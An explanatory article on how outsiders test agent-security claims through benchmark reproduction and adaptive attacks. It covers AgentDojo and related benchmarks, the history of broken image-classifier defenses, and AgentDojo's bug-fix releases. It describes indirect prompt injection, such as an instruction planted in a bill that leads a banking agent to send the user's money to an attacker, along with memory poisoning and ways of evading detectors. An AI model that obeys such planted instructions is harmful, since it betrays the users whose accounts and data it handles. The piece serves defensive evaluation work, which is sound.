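# Independent reproduction and adversarial extension of agent safety benchmarks

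## How a claim about an agent defense is tested

Outside researchers can check published claims about the security of AI agents through reproduction and adversarial extension. In a reproduction, people other than the original authors rerun a published evaluation to see whether they get the reported result. An adversarial extension adds attacks, tasks or environments to a benchmark to find failures that the original version missed. Developers usually support a defense for agents with a score on a public benchmark, so readers need to know what that score measures to judge how far to trust the defense.

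An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is a function with a fixed interface, such as one that reads a file, searches an inbox, or sends a bank transfer. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the function's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes its next call, and so on until it produces a final answer.

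Agents are vulnerable to attack through the text their tools return. The user's request and the contents of files, emails and web pages all reach the model in the same form, and the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in anything they can write to that the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection, and US government texts call the result agent hijacking. Outside checking is most advanced on this problem, and most of it uses the benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

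### One security case, from request to verdict

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a state, which is the data that the tools can read and change, such as messages, bookings or transactions. A user task is a legitimate job, such as paying a bill that the bank user has saved as a text file. An injection task is a harmful goal, such as sending as much of the user's money as possible to the attacker's account. A security case pairs a user task with an injection task.

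Before the run starts, the benchmark program has to put the attacker's text where the agent will read it. Every user task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls that solves it. The program uses this sequence to work out which data the agent needs to read, then fills the placeholders in that data with the attacker's text, in this case in the bill. The agent then receives the user's request and the list of tools, and calls the tool that reads files. The tool returns the bill with the attacker's instruction in it. An agent that resists the attack pays the bill and reports to the user, while a hijacked agent sends money to the attacker and may or may not also pay the bill.

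When the agent stops, two checkers run, which are pieces of code that decide whether the agent accomplished the user task and the injection task. The user task's checker takes the agent's final answer and the state of the bank before and after the run, and returns true if the agent paid the bill. The injection task's checker returns true if the attacker got what he wanted. The two results are computed separately, so all four combinations can occur. Two "true" results may be the worst outcome for a real user, because the bill is paid and nothing looks wrong, but the account is empty. Two "false" results are hard to interpret, because the agent may have spotted the attack and stopped, or may have got lost.

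Both checkers are ordinary deterministic code. Some benchmarks have a language model grade the runs instead, which takes much less labour, but Debenedetti and colleagues decided against it because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the grader too. A person must therefore write every check by hand, and one faulty check miscounts every case that uses it.

### Three scores

Adding up the verdicts gives three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when no attack is present, and utility under attack is the share that it solves while one is. (For utility under attack, Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the run leave no adversarial side effects.)

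At its release, AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. It paired each user task with every injection task in the same suite, which gave 629 cases: 240 in workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking. The collection has since grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It remains in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) evaluates 13 models from six providers on the same four suites.

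In the original experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 69% of the user tasks when there was no attack and 50% under attack. It carried out the attacker's task in 47.7% of the security cases.

A defense that blocked every tool call would reduce the attack success rate of a GPT-4o agent to zero, but the agent could no longer do any task that requires a tool. Milder versions of this problem do occur. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a classifier that scans each tool result for injections and aborts the run when it finds one. Attack success fell to about 8%, but utility under attack also fell, from 50% to 21%, because the classifier raised too many false alarms. They also tested a filter that has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, and then withholds the rest. This reduced attack success to 7.5%, with utility under attack at 56%. Attack success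 alone would not show that the filter leaves the assistant usable while the classifier mostly does not.

The classifier and the tool filter also represent different approaches. The classifier is a model-level defense, which relies on a model to recognise or resist malicious text. An action-level defense enforces rules outside the model about which tool calls may run. The tool filter is similar but simpler. The model still picks the tools, but it does so before it reads any of the attacker's text.

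A model can also seem secure because it is not capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. Cohere's Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models compared, at 0.95%, or six cases in 629, but it solved only a quarter of the user tasks when there was no attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to complete the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions. A claim about a defense therefore needs utility figures as well as security figures. However, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks and found that evaluation often covers safety only.

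### Three other benchmarks

InjecAgent, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), is a shorter test of indirect prompt injection. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts as if the agent had already called the right tool. The agent then receives one tool response containing the attacker's instruction, and the test checks what it does next.

Agent Security Bench (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more routes of attack and has ten scenarios and over 400 tools. It measures how often an agent uses the attacker's tools after the attacker injects instructions through the user's prompt or tool results, poisons the agent's memory, or plants a backdoor in its standing instructions.

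AgentHarm concerns a different danger, a malicious user. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 harmful tasks (440 with variants) and scored whether the agent refuses and, if it does not, how competently it completes the task. Each task has a harmless counterpart, which shows what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse.

Scores from one of these benchmarks do not carry over to another, even where the metric has the same name. The main attack success rates in InjecAgent leave out runs in which the model produced invalid output, while the rate in AgentDojo is calculated over all security cases. Zhan and colleagues reason that an invalid run is neither a success nor a failure of the attack. That is fair, but it means that a model can have a high rate based on only a few valid runs. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings with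 Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They obtained 0.10 (p = 0.94), so the rankings agreed no better than would be expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks conflict, because there were only four rankings and the benchmarks covered three different risks, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that is safe on one benchmark is safe in general.

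### What a score of zero is worth

Developers like to report that no attack succeeded. How much that establishes is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the true probability that an attack of the tested kind succeeds. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

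The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 629 cases the bound is 3/629, or 0.48%. Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is therefore compatible with a defense that fails once in about 210 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who sends a thousand poisoned emails should expect about five successes.

The usual margin-of-error formula hides the uncertainty in a result of zero successes. The margins that Debenedetti and colleagues report match the textbook normal approximation, which works well enough for a rate of 47.7% (plus or minus 3.9 points) but gives a margin of zero for zero successes in 629 cases. Wilson intervals, which Li and colleagues use, avoid this problem. For zero in 629, the two-sided 95% interval runs up to 0.61%.

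Even an upper bound of 0.48% is too favourable, because the 629 cases reuse 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals and so are not independent. Results clearly cluster. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal data to the attacker, never succeeded. If the outcome depended on the goal alone, the benchmark would hold 27 independent observations instead of 629, and the upper bound when no attack succeeds would be 10.5%. The correct bound for any given defense lies somewhere between the two figures, and we can't tell where from a single headline score.

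Recalculating the bound cannot fix a larger limitation, which is that its derivation treats each case as a random draw from a fixed pool of attacks, so it holds only for further draws from that pool. Most benchmark scores come from a static attack set, one whose attacks were fixed before anyone knew the defense under test. A real attacker studies the defense, tries different attacks, keeps what works, and can go outside the pool. An attack designed or optimised in this way against a particular defense is called an adaptive attack, and the 0.48% figure does not apply to it.

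AgentDojo's results show how much the choice of attack matters. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four ready-made attack texts on undefended GPT-4o. Three each succeeded in fewer than 6% of cases, and the fourth succeeded in 47.7%. Choosing the best of the four for each case raised the rate to 57.6%. A test using only the three weaker texts would have suggested that GPT-4o hardly needed a defense. Even choosing among the four is roughly a minimal form of adaptation, since none of them was written to defeat a specific defense.

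### Four kinds of outside work

A typical claim is that a defense cuts attack success on AgentDojo to zero while keeping benign utility at 70%. Outsiders can test this claim in four ways, each of which checks a different part of it.

Rerunning the same test checks whether the original score was a fluke or a reporting error. A different score casts doubt on the reported result, though the fault may lie in the rerun. For example, the *AgentDojo* page of Inspect Evals, a shared library of evaluations, compares results from its own version of the benchmark with those on the benchmark's leaderboard. For GPT-4o, benign utility was 68.8% in the rerun against 69.1% on the leaderboard, and utility under attack was 49.4% against 50.1%. Attack success was 31.4% against 47.7%, a gap far too wide for sampling error. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, attack success was close (8.5% against 7.3%),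 but both utility scores were about five points lower than on the leaderboard. The page lists some differences in set-up, including that all tasks are at version 1.2.1 and that Inspect Evals' own framework handles the agent's loop of tool calls, but it does not trace the GPT-4o gap to any of them. A successful rerun confirms only that the test gives this score, not that the test is a good one.

Testing a defense can also involve correcting the benchmark's checkers and tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues count tasks that no model can solve, faulty checks and badly documented tools among the errors. An attacker's goal that no agent could reach is especially misleading, because every defense gets credit for stopping it. Zhan and colleagues found this problem while building InjecAgent. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 had drafted lacked details that the tool required, so the attack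 would have failed against any agent, and they rewrote those instructions by hand. AgentDojo guards against this by running the injection tasks as if the user had asked for them, to see whether the agent can do them. A correction can confirm that attacks recorded as failures did fail. It can also raise or lower scores, often for every defense on the benchmark at once.

New tasks test how far the result generalizes. The tool filter described above did well because in many AgentDojo cases the user wants the agent to read something and the attacker wants it to send something, so withholding the sending tools doesn't hinder the user. The bill is a harder case because the user's task and the theft both need the payment tool. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the tools for the user task are enough to carry out the attack in 17% of the cases. If that share were 60%, the same filter would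 probably score much worse, even against the same attacker. An extension of this sort can refute the claim that a defense works for agents in general, though the original score remains accurate for the original tasks. If the defense also works on the new tasks, the general claim gains some support, but only for the kinds of tasks tested.

Testers can also keep the benchmark's tasks and checkers but design new attacks against the defense. This is the only one of the four tests that checks whether the defense is robust. A single adaptive attack that succeeds often refutes that claim. A failed attack shows that particular people, with the time and access they had, did not get through, which is weak evidence unless they were skilled and tried hard. Debenedetti and colleagues expected from the start that defenses might fail against adaptive attacks. One defense in their paper repeats the user's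 request after every tool call. It lowered attack success to 27.8%, but they judged it unlikely to withstand an attacker who knew about it. Their dataset documentation lists judging a defense by the default attacks alone under "unsuitable use cases".

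## Outside testing of defenses before language-model agents, 2017 to 2023

The expectation that a defense should withstand attacks designed against it began before AI agents, in research on image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label such as "truck" to a picture. Between 2017 and 2020, a few researchers attacked published defenses for classifiers in three large studies, all co-written by Nicholas Carlini.

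The studies concern adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common limit is a change of at most 8 to each pixel value on a scale of 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. Testers cannot check every alteration for a network of realistic size, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack can lower, so testing with a weak attack can make a defense seem more robust than it is.

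Most strong attacks rely on the gradient. The attacker chooses a quantity, the loss, that grows as the classifier gets closer to the wrong answer. The gradient indicates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the loss. The attacker moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, trims the result back to the permitted range, and repeats this hundreds of times. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the search fails, even when many mislabelled images lie within the permitted range.

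### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose such defenses. It considered three attackers. One does not know that the detector exists, another knows everything about it, and the third knows how the developers trained it but has to train and attack a copy, then hope that the same examples fool the original.

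Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against the attacker who was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with two older, simpler methods. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. All ten failed against the attacker with full knowledge. Carlini and Wagner judged that five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

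The original tests had mostly attacked the classifier without trying to evade the detector. One detector, trained to recognise adversarial examples as an extra class, caught 98.5% of those that Carlini and Wagner made without taking it into account. When they attacked the classifier and detector as a single system, they succeeded every time, and the altered images were on average only 10% further from the originals than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

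Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank border around each digit, where pixels are almost always zero in natural images and slightly above zero in adversarial ones. The difference disappeared in CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

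The detector that held up best runs the network many times with parts of it randomly switched off, and rejects an image if the answers vary. It caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They then worked out why the attack's search was getting stuck and changed the loss function, and 98% of attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the defense was partly robust.

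A weakness of this evidence is that Carlini and Wagner had to build their own versions of seven of the ten detectors, because the developers had not released code even after the two contacted them. They found the detector that dropped from 99% to 81% very hard to train, so a poor copy could account for some of that drop. But their copy caught 99% of the simple attacks, as the original had, so poor copying is probably not the main explanation.

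### Nine defenses at one conference, 2018

Developers soon began to test against strong gradient attacks, and some new defenses seemed to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. (They left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access.)

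Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The defense deprives the attacker of a usable gradient but leaves the mislabelled images where they were. This happened in three ways:

- A step in the defense has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so a small change in brightness usually changes nothing and then suddenly flips a digit.
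- The defense is random. One of them resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw misleads the attacker about the next.
- The computation is very long. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to "purify" the image first, passes it through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or blows up.

Athalye and colleagues recovered an approximate gradient in each case, for example by averaging over many random draws or by replacing the broken step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defense's developers had set. The developers of the random-resizing defense had considered an attack over more draws but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced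 accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Thermometer encoding shows that a reproducible result can still overstate robustness. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reran the developers' attack and also got 80%. When they used their own attack, accuracy was 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without thermometer encoding. The defense had made the network less robust because the network had trained against an attack that didn't work properly.

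The developers' results had contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than the attack with full access caused, even though an attacker with full access can always use the same examples. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a broken attack: one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, or an attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images.

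The other two of the nine papers used adversarial training or a close variant, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims, which were modest. The better of the two defenses, from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests, 2020

The criticism changed how developers tested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses that came with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To test whether this had made the newer defenses robust, they attacked thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen.

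The size of the drop varied widely, as some results from the two later studies show. The random-resizing figures are for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
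| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Most of the developers had attacked their own defenses, but badly. Many reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. Others optimised the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector, and an image gets through if the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The developers' attack on one version of the defense tried to satisfy all the wrong-class detectors at once, so it used most of the permitted alteration on detectors that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues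 targeted one class at a time, and accuracy for that version fell from 30% to 11%. They had expected this defense to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right. Another defense's developers left out a step in a standard attack that normally fixes the size of each change, and the defense itself used the same code.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they chose, but this result does not estimate how many published defenses fail, because they chose defenses that illustrated different ideas instead of sampling at random. They reported every defense they had chosen, so they did not drop any that resisted. The results are also more reliable than those of 2017, since code for every defense was public or available on request. The developers of twelve of the defenses confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the other one did not reply.

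Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust, so passing a fixed list of attacks is only a sanity check, even if every attack on the list was once adaptive.

### Open challenges and shared guidance

Three large studies could not cover a literature of thousands of papers, so researchers looked for more permanent arrangements. NeurIPS hosted competitions in 2017 and 2018 to find the most robust models, but each had a deadline and recorded only the best defenses at that moment. Mądry's group released its adversarially trained models and kept a leaderboard of attacks on them. Outsiders competed to lower the score of a fixed defense, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The leaderboard gave good evidence about those models, though the attacks may have become specialised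 to them over time. A website called RobustML listed the claims for many defenses next to outside evaluations, but it depended on volunteers to submit the evaluations, and too few did.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, February 2019) summarized what the field had learned about testing defenses. The nine researchers, from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, put the source text in a public repository and invited others to edit it, with an author list that could grow. They say developers should state a threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities) and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Developers should then try as hard as they can to break their own defense, and release the code and the trained model so that others can try.

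The guidance also explains why random testing is no substitute for an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who looks for one may find it quickly.

Some of the rules apply to attackers. An attack counts as a break only if it stays within the developers' stated threat model. If they claimed robustness to changes up to a certain size, a successful attack that uses larger changes, or measures them differently, may be useful research but does not refute the claim. Attackers should also count success separately for each image, using whichever attack works best on it.

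Much of the document is a checklist of common mistakes. Carlini and colleagues warn against following it mechanically, since useless defenses may pass every item and some of the strongest known defenses do not. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) objects that the procedure relies mainly on human experience, so it is doubtful whether the results reflect true robustness. The objection is fair, but Carlini and colleagues did not offer the checklist as a guarantee. They thought outside re-evaluation would be worthwhile even if every developer followed all of their advice, and they counted only about one re-evaluation paper for every ten that proposed a defense.

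### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tried to make outside testing routine with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard whose maintainers run the tests themselves. They use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model. Each attack runs on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the final score reflects the worst case over all four. For almost every model they tested, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Two of RobustBench's four lead authors, Maksym Andriushchenko and Edoardo Debenedetti, later led the work on AgentHarm and AgentDojo.

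Because AutoAttack cannot adapt to each defense, Croce and colleagues restrict which defenses may enter the leaderboard. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure on each input. These features are similar to those behind the obfuscated gradients of 2018. The maintainers acknowledge that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them once reliable standard tests exist for such defenses. Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model. Developers who withhold the model can list it temporarily with their own AutoAttack results, but the maintainers mark these entries as unverified and may later remove them.

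Outsiders can also submit stronger attacks on listed models through a form in the project's code repository. The leaderboard has separate columns for a model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. The two figures often hardly differ. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, they were 66.58% and 66.56%.

The results differed much more for a model that used k-Winners-Take-All, a defense designed to make the gradient useless. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Most of the final drop came from Square Attack, which suggested that the gradient attacks were not working properly. When AutoAttack's maintainers ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the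 gradient attacks achieved. The hand-designed attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced another network with the same defense to 0.16%. AutoAttack showed that the original claim was badly inflated, but it did not accurately measure the defense's remaining robustness.

*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness, but points out that RobustBench lists no undefended models for comparison. Readers can see how accurate a defended model is on ordinary images, but not how much the defense reduced that accuracy.

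### The defenders' side

Attackers have the advantage because they need only one success, as Athalye and colleagues point out. For the 2018 study, the attackers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing their security, so publishing a defense's code removes most of the effort of breaking it. Developers who follow the guidance therefore make their own work easier to refute, but many seem to have accepted this. When *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) re-tested several detectors, their developers shared code and answered questions.

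A defense can also be of some use even when its main claim fails. Carlini and Wagner had to alter CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as before to evade the detector that randomly switches off parts of the network, though people still could not see the alterations. They regarded it as the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, left some robustness in the underlying network that Tramèr and colleagues could not remove. They say that they do not claim the techniques they broke are worthless.

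Athalye and colleagues give a broken defense no credit for increasing the computing time an attack needs, since a defense is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That standard is right for testing worst-case robustness but too strict for a company whose attackers have limited time and easier targets elsewhere. Such a company would still need to measure how much work the defense adds for attackers, and a low success rate against old attacks does not measure that. Broken defenses can also do harm. Thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net all left adversarially trained networks less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

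### What does not carry over to agents

The main testing practices carried over to language models. In 2025, researchers re-tested twelve published defenses and again designed attacks against each one. But many of the earlier methods depended on features of image classification that agents lack.

The most important difference between testing image defenses and testing agent defenses is the limit on the attacker. With a cap on how much each pixel can change, both sides can agree on whether an attack was fair and measure how much a defense helps by how far the attacker has to alter the image. An attacker who can email an agent can write anything, at any length, and there is no agreed distance between a harmless email and a malicious one. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues noted that restricting attackers to small changes is not always appropriate. Malware, for instance, only has to keep working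 while it evades detection. A threat model for an agent has to specify other limits, such as which data the attacker can write to, how many attempts they get and whether they see the results. Two honest testers may choose different limits and get very different scores for the same defense.

The search for attacks is also harder with text. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient from one sentence to a slightly better one. For many commercial models, attackers have no access to the gradient. RobustBench excludes random classifiers, and this would rule out most agents because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

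Success is also less clear-cut for attacks on agents than for attacks on classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but an agent can follow the planted instructions and still fail at the attacker's task, as weak models on AgentDojo often did. This removes one of the best checks for a faulty attack. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, if only by replacing the image with one of something else, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty. With an agent, a rate below 100% does not show that the attack is faulty, even if the attacker can write anything.

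## How AgentDojo's authors handled outside corrections, 2024 to 2025

Two of AgentDojo's six authors knew the history of broken image defenses firsthand. Florian Tramèr had led the 2020 study of thirteen defenses, and the lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, had helped build RobustBench. When the team released AgentDojo in June 2024, they expected its first tasks and attacks to go out of date. They designed the software so others could add to it, and promised to fix errors.

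### An environment instead of a list of attacks

AgentDojo comes with a few ready-made attacks, but its authors, Debenedetti and colleagues, gave two reasons for not wanting these to define the test. First, the prompt injections available in 2024 were mostly generic texts not tailored to the model, whereas benchmarks for image classifiers could use attacks such as AutoAttack, which optimise against the defense being tested. Second, as Tramèr's 2020 study pointed out, someone can always build a weak defense that stops a particular attack. In a December 2024 post, Marc Fischer, another of the six authors, traced the decision to the long contest between attacks and defenses in research on adversarial examples.

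An outsider can add or replace four parts:

- **A task suite.** The core of a suite is the environment's state, a set of data objects. In the workspace suite these are an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Each tool is an ordinary function that declares which of the objects it needs, and the program copies its description into the agent's prompt. User tasks and injection tasks each bring a checker and a reference sequence of tool calls.
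- **An attack.** This is a function that receives a user task and an injection task and returns a text for each placeholder in the data. A helper function looks up which tools the user task requires and lists the placeholders in their output.
- **A defense.** The agent is a chain of components, and a defense can be one more link. The injection detector, for example, sits in the loop between the component that runs the tools and the model that reads the results. Someone with a completely different design can replace the whole chain, as long as the replacement accepts the user's request, the list of tools and the environment.
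- **A model.** The model is also a link in the chain, and since release 0.1.16 users have been able to supply their own.

Testers run AgentDojo with a single command that names a suite, a model, a defense and an attack, as Debenedetti and colleagues show on the package's download page. They can therefore compare two defenses fairly by changing the defense and keeping the other three fixed. Each injection task is paired with every user task in its suite, so adding one to the workspace suite, which started with 40 user tasks, creates 40 new security cases. Running all 629 original cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, and the 97 user tasks without attacks cost another $4, so money was not much of an obstacle to outside testing.

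The parts are less independent than the command suggests. If a user task's reference sequence is wrong, the program may put the attacker's text in a file that the agent never opens, and the benchmark then records a failed attack even though the agent never saw it. Attacks can also depend on assumptions about which model is running. Debenedetti and colleagues found that guessing the wrong model cut attack success against GPT-4o from 45.8% to 23.7%. Someone who tests a new model but leaves the old model's name in the attack settings could therefore roughly halve the measured attack success rate, making the new model look more secure than it is.

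Extensions also need upkeep because AgentDojo's programming interface changes, as its authors warn it may. Release 0.1.12 changed how the program represents a tool call, which affected anyone who had written their own model connection or defense component. Releases 0.1.14 and 0.1.30 also changed the interface.

An open design allows developers to write adaptive attacks but doesn't require them to. Their results carry the same name whether they run the default attacks or spend a month trying to break the defense. The authors can only advise against relying on the defaults.

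### What the authors promised to correct

In the dataset's documentation, Debenedetti and colleagues promised to fix bugs and described what they would count as an error. Their list includes tasks that the agent can solve without seeing the injection. Such a task may be a good test of utility, but it cannot test security because an agent that never reads the attacker's text cannot be influenced by it.

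AgentDojo's authors also tested their checkers automatically. For every user task and injection task, they ran the reference sequence of tool calls and confirmed that the checker accepted the result. This catches a checker that rejects the reference solution, but not one that rejects a different, equally good solution or accepts a bad one. Language models often find solutions that the task's writer did not think of, so these faults tend to surface when somebody runs a new model and reads the logs. The authors made that easier by releasing every conversation from their experiments, along with a notebook that regenerates the paper's figures and tables.

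### The corrections, release by release

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, collects the release notes for versions 0.1.0 to 0.1.34 on its page *Recent Releases of agentdojo*. Many of the releases only keep AgentDojo compatible with the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other model providers. These fixes also affect the scores, because a model that cannot call its tools properly appears both useless and safe. The authors reran the travel suite on Google's Gemini models after fixing one such problem.

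Eight releases changed the tasks, tools or checkers, or the way the benchmark's versions fit together:

| Package release | What changed | Credit in the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.9 | Travel suite | Lead author |
| 0.1.15 | Workspace checkers for injection tasks 4 and 5 | Nobody named |
| 0.1.16 | Banking checkers | Luca Beurer-Kellner, a co-author |
| 0.1.21 | Several task checkers (#20 to #26) | Outside user cw00h found the bugs; lead author combined the fixes in #28 |
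| 0.1.22 | Inconsistencies in benchmark versions | Outside user maxwbuckley found them; lead author fixed them in #40 |
| 0.1.23 | Various tasks (#45, #48, #50, #52) | Outside account with a name ending in "aisi" |
| 0.1.25 | Calendar tool that computed a wrong end time | Lead author |
| 0.1.30 | Benchmark version 1.2 (#75) | Lead author and outside account EricWinsorDSIT |

(Release 0.1.23 appears in the list as "v1.1.23", but it falls between 0.1.22 and 0.1.24.)

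Numbers with a hash sign refer to entries in the project's public tracker on GitHub, which hosts the code. An entry is either an issue, in which someone reports a problem, or a pull request, in which someone asks the maintainer to merge a change to the code.

The authors found the early faults themselves, and outsiders found most of the later ones. In releases 0.1.21 and 0.1.22, an outsider identified the problem and the lead author fixed it. The notes for 0.1.23 are the only ones that credit an outside account alone with fixing tasks.

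The notes do not list employers, and although some account names look like abbreviations of government bodies, a user name does not establish who someone works for. One government contribution, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is documented. According to the catalogue entry for *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the institute's fork of AgentDojo, most of its bug fixes have been merged upstream, but the entry does not specify which releases include them.

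AgentDojo's notes for release 0.1.21 mention "several bugs in tasks verifications" but do not describe the bugs or estimate their effect on published scores. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), by another team, returns to a 2024 benchmark of office tasks, lists representative corrections and measures how far the corrections moved the scores. One fault concerned requests about the last *N* days. The answer key started the period at today's date minus *N*, which was one day too early. For the last seven days, counting today, the key covered eight, so an agent that had counted correctly could lose marks. Readers can use that description to work out which earlier results to distrust, but to do the same for AgentDojo they would have to compare the old and new code.

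### Two faults worked through

The most informative release note about a checker is the one for 0.1.15, which describes imprecise checks for injection tasks 4 and 5 in the workspace suite. In some edge cases, the check for task 4 returned false even though the model had carried out the attacker's task correctly.

The note does not give the exact condition, but a hypothetical case shows how such a fault can pass the authors' safeguard. Suppose the attacker wants a copy of a confidential message, and the checker requires the outgoing email to match the original exactly. The reference solution copies the text verbatim, so it passes. If a hijacked agent adds "Hello" at the top, it leaks the same information, but the checker records a failed attack because the text no longer matches.

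The actual fault made the measured attack success rate too low. Injection task 4 accounted for 40 of the 629 original cases, each pairing it with a different user task. If the checker had missed every success among them, the overall rate would have been at most 6.4 percentage points too low, and the actual error was probably much smaller because the fault affected only edge cases. An error of this size hardly matters for a high rate like GPT-4o's 47.7%, but a single missed success would make a defense's reported rate of zero false. The error also makes every defense on the benchmark look better, so comparing defenses would not reveal it.

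The second fault was in the tool for changing a scheduled payment in AgentDojo's banking suite. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the tools in four agent benchmarks with their descriptions. The payment tool's optional inputs include the amount, the recipient and whether the payment recurs. The code updates the recurrence setting only if the new value counts as true in Python, so it ignores a value of false as if no value had been given. It should have checked whether the agent had supplied a value.

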